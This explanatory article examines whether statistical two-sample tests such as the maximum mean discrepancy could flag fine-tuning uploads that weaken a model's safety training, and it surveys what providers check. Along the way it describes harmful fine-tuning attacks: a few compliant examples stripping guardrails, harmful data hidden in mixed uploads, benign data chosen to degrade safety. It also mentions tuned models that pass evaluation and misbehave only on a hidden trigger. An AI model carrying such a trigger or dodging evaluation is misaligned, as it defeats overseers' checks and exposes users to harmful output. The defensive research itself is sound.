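# Statistical tests on fine-tuning datasets as a check for safety loss before training

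## What can a customer's dataset do to a safety-trained model, and what do providers check?

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a fairly small set of examples so that it picks up a task, a format or a tone. Several companies sell this as a service. A customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of its own model on them and runs that copy for the customer. The developer has already safety-trained the original model, teaching it to refuse requests for malware, hate speech and the like. Fine-tuning can undo part of that training, whether the customer intends it or not. This is usually called safety degradation, a rise after fine-tuning in how often a model complies with harmful requests or otherwise misbehaves.

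A provider would rather learn that a dataset could weaken a model's safety before training on it than after. One candidate for this check is a two-sample test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether two collections of data come from the same distribution. The provider would compare each upload with a reference dataset of its choosing and use the result to decide whether to hold the upload back. The main candidate for the comparison is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. How much such a test could add depends on how uploads affect models and what providers already check.

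### From upload to served model

The provider safety-trains the model before the customer fine-tunes it. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) call this safety training the alignment stage and treat the customer's fine-tuning as a second stage.

The customer first uploads a file of training examples. In the format that OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* prescribes, each line contains a user's message and the answer the model should give. The customer then picks a base model and a training method and starts the job, which takes minutes or hours. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers resemble those in the file. To save time and money, some services train only a small subset of the weights, using a technique that Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*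 describes as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). When the job finishes, the customer gets an identifier for the new model and sends prompts to it over the internet, while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

A safety check can sit at four points along this path:

- Before training, the provider can inspect the file.
- During training, it can change the process itself, for instance by mixing safety examples into the customer's data.
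- Before release, it can put harmful test prompts to the tuned model and count how many the model answers.
- In use, it can filter the prompts that come in and the answers that go out.

Inspecting the file before training can save the provider the cost of a training run. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, customers are not charged for jobs that fail a safety check, so Microsoft bears the cost of training on any bad dataset it catches only afterward. Providers could also repeat the safety training after each job, but Huang and colleagues note that alignment datasets are too large for a provider to do this for every request.

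Checks on the finished model also have weaknesses. Their results can be noisy, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found across 150 tuned checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets. Harmfulness scores varied, often substantially, between models tuned on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. They also varied for a single model when the experimenters changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. A model near the pass mark may therefore pass or fail by chance. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) also warns that a tuned model may behave well under evaluation and misbehave only under a trigger condition known to the attacker. Screening the dataset before training avoids both problems in these forms, but it has to predict harm before it occurs.

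### Three kinds of dataset that lower safety

Researchers usually measure safety loss by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. If a model answers 6 of 300 such prompts before fine-tuning and 60 afterwards, its ASR rises from 2% to 20%.

The crudest way to weaken a model's safety training is to upload examples that show a model complying with harmful requests. In the best-known measurement, published in October 2023 and summarised in a Stanford HAI policy brief (2024), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, through the public service. Ten examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to break its guardrails, and the tuned model complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware and hate speech. The model is several generations old, and the figure may not apply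 to those on sale now. The result can be reconciled with Microsoft's advice to customers that ten examples are too few to influence a model's responses noticeably, because that advice concerns learning a new task. A model may need far less data to stop refusing harmful requests than to learn a skill.

A mixed upload hides a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. The share of safety-degrading examples in the upload is its contamination fraction, ε. Huang and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that they had first safety-trained. They tuned it on a standard sentiment-classification dataset (SST2) mixed with rising shares of harmful data. The model became substantially more harmful as the share grew, and the safety training did little to prevent this. Accuracy on the sentiment task hardly fell, so a customer or provider who checked only task performance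 would see nothing wrong.

Huang and colleagues think mixed uploads more often come without malice, from customers who gather data from real use and do not or cannot filter out the harmful material. They worry more about deliberate attacks, because the harmful answers would come from the provider's own servers and the provider could hardly deny liability.

An upload in which every example is harmless is difficult for any screen. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on "completely benign, and commonly used, datasets" also weakened safety, to a lesser degree. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2024 follow-up by He and colleagues ranked examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers, by how close they were to harmful examples in the model's internal representations and in the changes that training on them would cause. A subset chosen this way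 damaged safety more than harmless data otherwise would. So harmless examples differ in how much they weaken a model's safety, and one can compute signs of this difference before training.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) later confirmed, in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, that purely benign samples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. They ran a range of attacks and defences under one protocol and also found that the strength of attacks depends heavily on the model and does not rise or fall steadily with its size, so a provider cannot infer the risk to its own model from results on another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* adds that the content of a general-purpose dataset affects how much safety a model loses, which must be true for any test on the data to work.

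### What providers do with uploads in late 2026

The market for this kind of check is changing because OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that the early experiments attacked. Under OpenAI's published timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the preceding 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Models already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

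Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI models through its Azure cloud and is phasing it out more slowly. Under its mid-2026 retirement schedule, existing customers can keep training GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027. For everyone else, training was due to end when the base models retired in October 2026. Microsoft has also offered a few open-weight models for tuning, including Llama 3.3 70B. Google is expanding its fine-tuning service, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from 20 November 2026. Companies that host open-weight models, such as Fireworks AI, also sell fine-tuning.

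Providers accept datasets of widely varying sizes. OpenAI and Microsoft both accept as few as 10 examples and advise customers to start with 50. OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples, while Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* advises at least 100 to 500. Fireworks accepts as few as 3 examples and as many as 3 million, and Google Cloud allowed 10 million text examples for its Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models. A statistical test would have to work across this whole range, and the smallest permitted uploads are about as large as the one that compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety.

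Microsoft gives the fullest account of what happens to an upload, in a document covering GPT-4o and GPT-4. Before training, it evaluates the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and checks the answers for the same four harms. A model that scores too high cannot be deployed. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft also promises not to store training data in connection with these evaluations and to keep only the result, deployable or not. This protects customers but would make it harder to build a reference set from past uploads.

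OpenAI documents its check before release in more detail than its check before training. The safety section of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, "illicit" advice and sensitive data, with a pass threshold for each. If too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* mentions a scan of images before training. OpenAI's *Safety checks* adds that an entire organisation can lose access after repeated policy violations.

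Google's instructions for creating a tuning job include an optional quality evaluation but no safety screen, though Google may screen uploads without listing it there. When Gemini's text models are in use, the filters described in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* block harmful output but don't change the models' own behaviour.

A rejected customer learns fairly little about the reason. Microsoft's sample message lists the categories of harm and ends with "Please fix the data and try again," but it does not identify the offending examples. OpenAI likewise lists the categories in which a tuned model failed. When OpenAI refuses the file itself, the customer may learn even less. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who describes the data as clean reports an "unsafe training file" error and asks what triggers it. In another thread, *Fine tuned model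 failing on safety evals*, a customer reran an old job with the same data, seed and settings, and the new model failed a check that the earlier one had passed. A reply mentioned an OpenAI update to prevent a recurrence. These are complaints from aggrieved users, so they don't show how often such problems occur. A test that flags a dataset as a whole would make rejections even harder to explain, because there would be no single example to name.

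### Why look at the dataset as a whole

The training-data checks that providers describe are meant to detect harmful content. The standard method is pointwise screening, in which a moderation classifier judges each example on its own. Huang and colleagues tested one classifier that missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. Better classifiers will make fewer mistakes, but they won't help with an upload of harmless examples, because even a perfect classifier would correctly pass every one.

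The risk in such an upload must come from what the examples have in common or what they all lack. Suppose a customer uploads 500 requests, each answered immediately and in full. No single example shows that the set contains no refusals. Seeing this requires looking at all 500 together, which a two-sample test is designed to do.

The finding by He and colleagues gives this idea some support, since it links the damage done by harmless examples to how close they are to harmful ones. But He and colleagues scored examples one at a time, so a provider might get some of the same benefit by scoring each example for closeness to harmful data instead of for harmful content. The case for testing whole datasets is strongest where each example carries only a faint signal and these signals add up across hundreds of examples.

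Mixed uploads pull in the opposite direction. Write B for the distribution of the customer's harmless examples and H for that of the harmful ones. A distribution here is the underlying pattern of how likely each kind of example is, and a dataset is a sample from it. The upload as a whole then follows

P = (1 − ε)B + εH, so that P − B = ε(H − B).

If 2% of the examples in a dataset are harmful, the dataset as a whole shifts by only one fiftieth of the difference between harmful and harmless data. A classifier that checks each example separately avoids this dilution. Dataset-level tests and per-example classifiers seem more like complements than substitutes.

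To compare texts numerically, a provider first converts each one into an embedding, a vector of often hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the text. These vectors can come from an encoder, a model built to produce them, or from the internal state of the language model itself. Texts that are alike in the respects the encoder picks up get similar vectors. An upload of 500 examples becomes a group of 500 points, the reference set becomes another group, and the test measures how far apart the two groups are.

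Even two samples from the same source will be some distance apart by chance. The test therefore starts from a null hypothesis, the default assumption that the upload and the reference set come from the same distribution. It calculates how large a distance chance would usually produce if that were true, and flags the upload if the observed distance is larger.

A provider can judge such a test by its false alarm rate and its power. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless datasets that the test flags, and power is the probability that it flags a dataset it should flag. Raising the threshold for flagging lowers both. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a provider that receives 1,000 harmless uploads a month would hold back about 50 of them.

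These rates apply to whole datasets, and an error rate per example can translate into a very different rate per dataset. If a provider used the classifier that wrongly flags 3.64% of harmless examples, and rejected any dataset with at least one flagged example, it would reject about 84% (1 − 0.9636^50) of harmless 50-example datasets, assuming the classifier's errors are independent. A provider that screens examples individually therefore needs a rule for combining the results, such as a maximum share of flagged examples, while a two-sample test gives a single result for the whole dataset.

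The provider wants to know whether an upload will make the model less safe, but the test only detects whether it differs from the reference set. The test can be held to a chosen error rate when the null hypothesis is true, meaning that the upload comes from the same distribution as the reference set. Customers' data seldom does. A law firm that uploads contract summaries is paying for fine-tuning because its documents differ from what the model handles by default. Such a benign shift, a difference that does not lower safety, makes the null hypothesis false. With enough examples, the test will flag the law firm's upload, which is statistically correct but a false alarm for the provider.

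## How does a two-sample test compare two collections of text?

Whether a two-sample test flags the law firm's upload depends on which differences the test picks up and how large a difference it lets pass. The provider settles both when it sets up the test. With the MMD, the procedure has four steps:

1. Turn every example in the upload and in the reference set into an embedding, using the same encoder for both.
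2. Choose a kernel, a function that takes two embeddings and returns a number for how alike they are.
3. Compute one number, the test statistic, from the average similarity within the upload, within the reference set and between the two.
4. Pool the two collections, divide the pool at random many times, and count how often a random division gives a statistic at least as large as the real one.

The encoder limits which differences the test can detect, since the test cannot distinguish two texts with the same embedding. The later steps work on vectors from any encoder.

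### The distance between two collections

A common choice of kernel is the Gaussian,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between two embeddings and σ, the bandwidth, sets the scale on which they count as close. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1. At a distance of one bandwidth the similarity is 0.61, and at three bandwidths it is 0.01.

Each kernel corresponds to a second space, often with far more dimensions than the embeddings have, and to a rule for placing each embedding in it. A distribution's average position in that space is its mean embedding, μ. Despite the name, a mean embedding represents a whole distribution and not a single text. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that the MMD between the upload's distribution P and the reference distribution Q is the distance between their mean embeddings:

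MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖.

Nobody has to work out positions in the second space, because the squared distance reduces to three average similarities:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here E means the average, x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The distance is large when examples are much more similar to others in their own collection than to those in the other collection.

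The "maximum" in the name comes from an equivalent definition, which uses functions that give each embedding a score and vary smoothly, in a sense that the kernel defines. Each function has an average score under P and another under Q, and the MMD is the largest difference between these two averages across all such functions.

A provider has only samples, so it has to estimate the distance. With m uploaded examples x₁, …, xₘ and n reference examples y₁, …, yₙ, the unbiased estimator is

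MMD²ᵤ = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums run over all pairs with i ≠ j and the third over every pairing of an uploaded example with a reference example. "Unbiased" means that the estimates average out to the true squared distance over many samples. Leaving out i = j matters because each example has a similarity of 1 with itself, which would inflate the first two terms. If the two distributions are the same, the true value is 0 and the estimate falls on either side of it, so a negative "squared distance" is not a mistake.

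### A worked example

Suppose an encoder reduces each text to a single score. The three examples in the reference set score 0.0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the three in the upload score 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The kernel is Gaussian with a bandwidth of 1, so two scores a distance d apart have a similarity of exp(−d²/2).

| Comparison | Distances | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Within the reference set | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | (0.980 + 0.980 + 0.923) / 3 = 0.961 |
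| Within the upload | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.961 |
| Between the two | 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.4 | 5.456 / 9 = 0.606 |

The statistic is 0.961 + 0.961 − 2 × 0.606 = 0.710.

This number means little on its own because it depends on the kernel and the sample size. The permutation test compares it with the values obtained by reassigning the labels "reference" and "upload". If both groups came from the same distribution, every assignment of the labels would be equally likely. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores get the label "upload", and the statistic can be computed for each.

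The real labelling gives 0.710, and so does the labelling that swaps the two groups completely, because the formula treats both groups alike. The next highest value, 0.076, comes from exchanging 0.4 and 1.0, and all the others are negative. The p-value is the share of labellings with a statistic at least as large as the real one, which here is 2 in 20, or 0.1. With three examples on each side, the p-value could not be lower than this, however far apart the groups were. A provider that flags uploads at a p-value of 0.05 or less would not flag this one, although the two groups do not overlap.

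The smallest possible p-value falls quickly as the samples grow. With four examples on each side, there are 70 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. Fireworks accepts uploads of three examples, but a provider could compare those three with a reference set of 100, which allows 176,851 labellings. The test would then be limited by low power rather than by the smallest possible p-value.

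Realistic datasets have too many possible labellings to check them all. The provider instead draws perhaps 999 at random, adds the real one and calculates the share from those 1,000, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.001. A provider that wants a lower false alarm rate than that needs to draw more labellings.

The same similarities can also help explain a rejection. The witness function is the smooth function that produces the largest difference in average scores. Up to a scaling factor, its value for an example is that example's average similarity to the upload minus its average similarity to the reference set. In the worked example, the value is 0.48 for the score of 1.4 and 0.25 for the score of 1.0, so 1.4 does more to set the upload apart. A provider could rank a customer's examples by this value and list the highest ones, which partly addresses the concern that a test on the whole dataset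 doesn't identify any particular example. But the highest-ranked examples are those that are unlike the reference set, and they are not necessarily the harmful ones.

### What the shuffle and the kernel guarantee

Shuffling controls the false alarm rate at any sample size, without assumptions about the shape of the distributions. Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that need no shuffling, but these are very conservative because they must hold in the worst case. With 50 examples on each side and a 5% false alarm rate, one of these thresholds is an estimated MMD of about 0.69, while the maximum for a Gaussian kernel is 1.41.

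The shuffle assumes that the examples are independent. If a customer writes 500 examples from ten templates, they are closer to ten independent examples than to 500. The shuffle still treats them as 500, so the test will flag such uploads too often.

The threshold can also be based on ordinary variation between datasets. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses the MMD to compare linguistic features of human and model-written text, and judges the result against the variation between samples of human writing. A provider could likewise measure how far ordinary harmless uploads lie from the reference set and flag an upload only if it lies unusually far away by comparison, though this would no longer test whether two distributions are identical.

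If the kernel is universal, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Gretton and colleagues prove this for embeddings confined to a bounded region, where the Gaussian kernel is universal. Some simpler kernels lack this guarantee. For example, a polynomial kernel of degree two compares only means, variances and, with several dimensions, correlations, so it misses differences between two distributions that share these but differ in how often extreme values occur.

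With a universal kernel and enough data, the test will detect any difference between the two distributions of embeddings, but it might need far more data than a provider has. Gretton and colleagues show that no two-sample test can guarantee a given power at a fixed sample size without some assumption about the difference. In a rough version of their argument, one draws 2,500 texts from a very varied distribution and defines a second distribution that picks at random from those 2,500. The distributions differ because the second can produce only those texts. But more often than not, 50 draws from the second will contain no repeats, and they are then indistinguishable from 50 draws from the first.

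So a provider has to bet on the kind of difference it expects, and it places much of that bet by choosing a kernel.

### Choosing a kernel

With a Gaussian kernel, the main choice is the bandwidth. The MMD is of little use to the provider if the bandwidth is so small that every example resembles only itself, or so large that all examples look alike. In the worked example, the statistic falls from 0.710 to 0.18 with a bandwidth of 0.1, and to 0.01 with a bandwidth of 10. The p-value stays at 0.1 because the groups are so well separated that the real labelling still gives the highest value. In messier data, a poor bandwidth can make a real difference hard to distinguish from noise.

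As a rule of thumb, Gretton and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, which would be 0.8 in the worked example. Each upload then gets its own bandwidth, so a provider can't compare the distances of different uploads. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models prepare training data, uses the MMD to compare candidate datasets with a sample from a target domain. It fixes the encoder and the bandwidth so that the distances are comparable. A provider that wants to rank uploads, or to apply one distance threshold to all of them, would also have to keep both fixed.

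A single bandwidth also treats every region of the embedding space alike. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, instead train a neural network to produce the features on which a Gaussian kernel then operates. They don't train it simply to make the MMD large, because a larger distance is no help if its random variation grows as well. They maximise the ratio

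J = MMD² / σ₁,

where σ₁ measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample when the two distributions differ. (It has nothing to do with the bandwidth.) For large samples, the kernel with the highest J has approximately the highest power.

Their most informative experiment compared CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled images, with CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt at a fresh test set for it. They trained each test on 1,000 images from each collection and ran it on another 1,031. The learned kernel detected a difference in 74.4% of runs, against 31.6% for a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth they tuned by the same criterion. The gain was slight on particle-physics data, where average power was 57.9% against 56.4%, and none of these experiments used text.

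If the same examples are used both to train the kernel and for the test, the kernel will fit their accidental differences and the usual shuffle will no longer be valid. Liu and colleagues therefore split the data, which would leave only 25 examples for testing from an upload of 50. A provider could instead train the kernel in advance on datasets known to have weakened a model, leaving every example in a new upload available for the test. Liu and colleagues say that using a kernel from a related task can work well. But this depends on whether the features learned for one task suit the differences in the other, and a new kind of harmful dataset might well differ in ways the old ones did not.

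Another way to avoid choosing a single kernel is to use many at once. If a provider ran ten independent tests, each at a 5% false alarm rate, and flagged any upload that failed at least one, it would flag about 40% of harmless uploads. MMDAgg, from Schrab and colleagues, gives each kernel a stricter threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate at the chosen level. MMD-FUSE, from Biggs and colleagues, combines the kernels' results into one statistic and runs the label-shuffling test on that statistic.

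MMD-FUSE and MMDAgg are now standard baselines. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) runs them alongside single-kernel tests, using 1,999 shuffles for MMD-FUSE and two sets of 1,999 resamples for MMDAgg. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines kernels while accounting for the correlations between their results, and reports higher power than MMDAgg for a range of differences. If a provider does not know what the next harmful dataset will look like, a test that combines kernels seems a safer default than one that uses a single bandwidth. It still cannot detect differences that the embeddings do not capture.

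The energy distance, which Székely and Rizzo developed, does without a bandwidth altogether. It uses plain distances in place of similarities:

2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖.

In the worked example, the energy distance is 2 × 1.0 − 0.267 − 0.267 = 1.47. It is a squared MMD (up to a constant factor) with a kernel built from distances, and the same shuffle gives a p-value. The provider has one fewer setting to choose but cannot tune the test to a finer or coarser scale.

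### What the comparison costs

The MMD compares every example with every other, so doubling both collections roughly quadruples the work. This is trivial for a few hundred examples, but an upload of 3 million, which Fireworks allows, contains about 4.5 trillion pairs on its own. A provider could test a random subset, or use an estimate from Gretton and colleagues that compares each example only once and is therefore faster but noisier.

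*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses another option, a nearest-neighbour test. It pools the two collections and counts how often the nearest neighbours of a reference example are also reference examples. If the distributions are the same, the neighbours should be a random mixture of both collections. In timing runs on synthetic samples of up to 32,768 points, the MMD ran out of graphics memory at smaller sample sizes than this test did. The test was designed for cases where one collection is the reference and the other is suspected of differing from it, which is also a provider's situation.

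In *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) also object to how much computation the MMD and repeated shuffling require. They train a language model to estimate how unpredictable each document is and compare the averages of the two groups. This is quick once the model is trained, but two collections with entirely different content can have the same average.

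### Training a classifier instead

A provider can also train a classifier to tell uploaded examples from reference examples. If the two collections come from the same distribution, the task is impossible and the classifier will do no better than guessing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this into a test in five steps:

1. Label the examples of one collection 0 and those of the other 1.
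2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train the classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Calculate how likely such an accuracy would be by guessing alone.

The last step needs no shuffling. If the two collections don't differ and each supplies half of the held-out examples, the number of correct guesses follows the same distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. With 100 held-out examples, 59 or more correct guesses would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so a provider that accepts a 5% false alarm rate would flag the upload at 59 or above.

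Unlike a moderation classifier, the classifier in a two-sample test is trained from scratch for each upload and learns whatever distinguishes that upload from the reference set. Its accuracy is also easier to explain to a customer than a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and the examples it most confidently assigns to the upload show how the two sets differ.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on text by comparing papers from different subject categories of a machine-learning conference. With 138 to 394 test examples, a small neural network distinguished the categories in every run for all five pairs. The standard MMD test had 87.6% to 100% power on the same pairs. However, these are large differences in subject matter, which a provider would mostly want to ignore.

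A classifier-based test also requires splitting the data. Training on more examples improves the classifier but leaves fewer to show that its accuracy isn't due to chance. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) concludes that such tests don't suit small datasets, and that they lose power because accuracy can only change in steps of one example.

Liu and colleagues show that the classifier test is closely related to the MMD. If the kernel depends only on which side of the classifier's boundary each example falls, the MMD equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and one half. This kernel ignores the classifier's confidence, so a borderline classification counts as much as an obvious one. Comparing the two groups' average scores keeps that information. In the CIFAR experiment, the accuracy-based test detected the difference in 45.2% of runs, the score-based test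 in 52.9%, and the learned-kernel test in 74.4%.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, applied this idea to safety prompts. They had trained models to refuse harmful requests and wanted to know whether their evaluation benchmarks differed from the training data. They embedded the prompts and trained a logistic regression classifier to tell the two sources apart. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random prompt from one source a higher score than a random prompt from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUCs for the three benchmarks against the training prompts were between 0.964 and 0.998, while the AUC for one half of the training prompts against the other was 0.503. Embedding the prompts with a second encoder gave nearly the same results.

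The method evidently works on short safety-related texts and does not report a difference when there is none. But Kumar and colleagues labelled about 89% of the training prompts as clearly harmful, so the classifier was separating one collection of mostly harmful prompts from another, probably by their wording and mix of topics. A high AUC therefore does not show that an upload is dangerous.

### Model Equality Testing

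The most thorough use of the MMD on language-model text compares models' outputs rather than their training data. Companies that host an open-weight model sometimes compress it to save money, or alter it in other ways, without telling their customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, examined whether a customer could detect such changes from the model's answers alone. The customer sends the same prompts to the hosted model and to a trusted copy, collects several answers to each, and tests whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

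Their kernel compares only answers to the same prompt. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). They call it the Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ.

The Hamming kernel is not universal, because its MMD depends only on how often each token occurs at each position, not on how tokens combine. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, while another model answers "yes no" and "no yes" equally often. Both models put "yes" in each position half the time, so the Hamming MMD between them is zero, even though they have no answers in common.

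Gao and colleagues compared the Hamming kernel with two universal kernels. One counts every string of tokens that two answers share, and is slow to compute. The other counts only exact matches between whole answers. Each test used 25 prompts asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with answers of up to 50 tokens. They tested five models, along with altered versions that were either compressed or watermarked (a watermark hides a statistical signature in the choice of words). With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the Hamming kernel had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false alarm rate, and both universal kernels did worse.

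A kernel that cannot detect some differences can still have more power on small samples than one that can detect them all, provided it can detect the ones that matter. The exact-match kernel could detect any difference in principle, but it might need an enormous number of answers. In a small sample of 50-token answers, hardly any two are identical, so nearly all the similarities are zero. The Hamming kernel misses some differences, but it gets some information from every pair.

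That condition did not hold for one alteration, in which the hosted model used 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, a mild form of compression. The Hamming kernel had little power to detect this change and gained it only slowly with more data, though other tests eventually detected the change every time. Results also varied between models. With ten answers per prompt, the Hamming test detected 8-bit compression in every trial for two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but in only 8% of trials for Llama-3.1 8B, hardly more than its false alarm rate.

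Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or code. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time. This was true even when they tuned the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia passages, so fine-tuning on one subject had measurably changed how the model wrote about another. This fits the finding that harmless data can affect a model's safety, though the experiment measured only whether the answers had changed, not whether they had become less safe.

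In the summer of 2024, they ran the test on 31 commercial versions of four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. On a set of coding problems, a larger MMD between two versions tended to come with a larger gap in accuracy, though MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in that gap (R² = 0.39).

A provider screening uploads has a harder task for two reasons. First, Gao and colleagues could hold the prompts fixed, so differences in topic cancelled out. Customers bring their own prompts, so a test on the raw text would mostly detect the customer's line of business. Second, a hosted model may be identical to the released one, so the null hypothesis is worth testing, but a customer's dataset will hardly ever match the reference set.

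Both problems require a kernel that ignores most differences. Gao and colleagues point out that a kernel can compare a single feature, such as whether an answer passes an automatic check, so that the test responds only to a difference in the pass rate. A provider could do this with refusals. If 4% of the answers in the reference set were refusals and none in the upload were, the MMD would be 0.04, whatever the subject matter. This test could flag the upload of 500 requests that are all answered in full, but it would be just as likely to flag the law firm's contract summaries, which also contain no refusals.

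## What should an uploaded dataset be compared with?

An ordinary two-sample test flags harmless uploads more often as they grow, because its null hypothesis of "same distribution" is false for nearly every legitimate upload. The permutation threshold for the squared MMD shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples on each side. Suppose the threshold is 0.020 with 50 examples, and the law firm's contract summaries have a true squared MMD of 0.005 from the reference set. An upload of 50 summaries will usually pass. With 500, the threshold falls to about 0.002 and the test will usually flag the upload, although the firm has only added more of the same harmless data.

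Researchers who detect machine-written text face the same problem. *Deep Kernel Relative Test for Machine-generated Text Detection*, by Song, Yuan and colleagues, points out that two-sample tests adapt well to text from newer language models but assume that all human writing follows the same distribution as the samples already collected. The tests therefore tend to misjudge text by people who write differently, which limits their use for checking academic work.

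### How shift tests react to harmless differences

The best measurements of this problem come from models that classify rows of a table, such as those that predict whether a borrower will default. Such a model may become less accurate when its inputs change, and its operator wants a warning only about changes that reduce accuracy.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) replaces the usual null hypothesis with one about the model. Its test, Detectron, trains extra classifiers to match the original model's predictions on its training data and to differ from them on the new data. If the training data largely determine how to classify the new inputs, it will be hard to train classifiers whose predictions differ. The null hypothesis is that their predictions differ from the model's no more often on the new data than on unseen data from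 the training distribution. Detectron can work with as few as ten new examples.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) adapted this idea to prior-fitted networks, which classify new rows by reading a set of labelled rows, without further training. Its method, CALD, briefly retrains the model's output layers to contradict the model's own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a labelled "anchor" set. These aims conflict more when the new batch is familiar, which keeps the anchor error high, so CALD treats an unusually low anchor error as a sign of harmful shift.

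One study compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 datasets, using batches of 128 rows. It counted a shift as benign if the model's accuracy fell by less than about 4.8 percentage points, and seven of the shifts were benign. With thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate on unshifted data, the MMD test flagged every batch from five of these seven datasets. The model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points on one of the five, a set of census income records.

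Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at four of the benign datasets. The table gives each method's AUC for distinguishing shifted batches from unshifted ones. The researchers ran CALD on two models, TabPFN and TabICL.

| Dataset | Fall in accuracy (points) | MMD | Nearest neighbours | CALD on TabPFN | CALD on TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmission | −2.3 (a rise) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
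| Bank marketing | 4.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Credit default | 2.8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Folktables income | 3.1 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.624 | 0.899 |

Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the familiar data, also had an AUC of at least 0.968 on all four datasets. Two detectors based on the model's outputs were less consistent, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.87 in some cases. CALD raised an alarm on all four datasets with at least one of its two models, though it is designed to ignore benign shifts. Over all seven datasets, it still did better than the MMD. With the better of its two models for each dataset, it raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four of the seven.

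Nguyen and colleagues explain the false alarms with an exact formula for the fall in accuracy:

Δ = E[(r − 1)ℓ].

E averages over the familiar data, r is how many times more common an input has become, and ℓ is 1 where the model makes a mistake and 0 elsewhere. Δ depends only on changes in how often the mistakes come up. Suppose a model errs on 10% of inputs. If a shift doubles that share, accuracy falls by 10 points. If a shift moves 10% of the inputs from one type that the model handles correctly to another such type, accuracy stays the same. Both shifts move the same amount of data, so a detector that measures any movement will tend to react to both.

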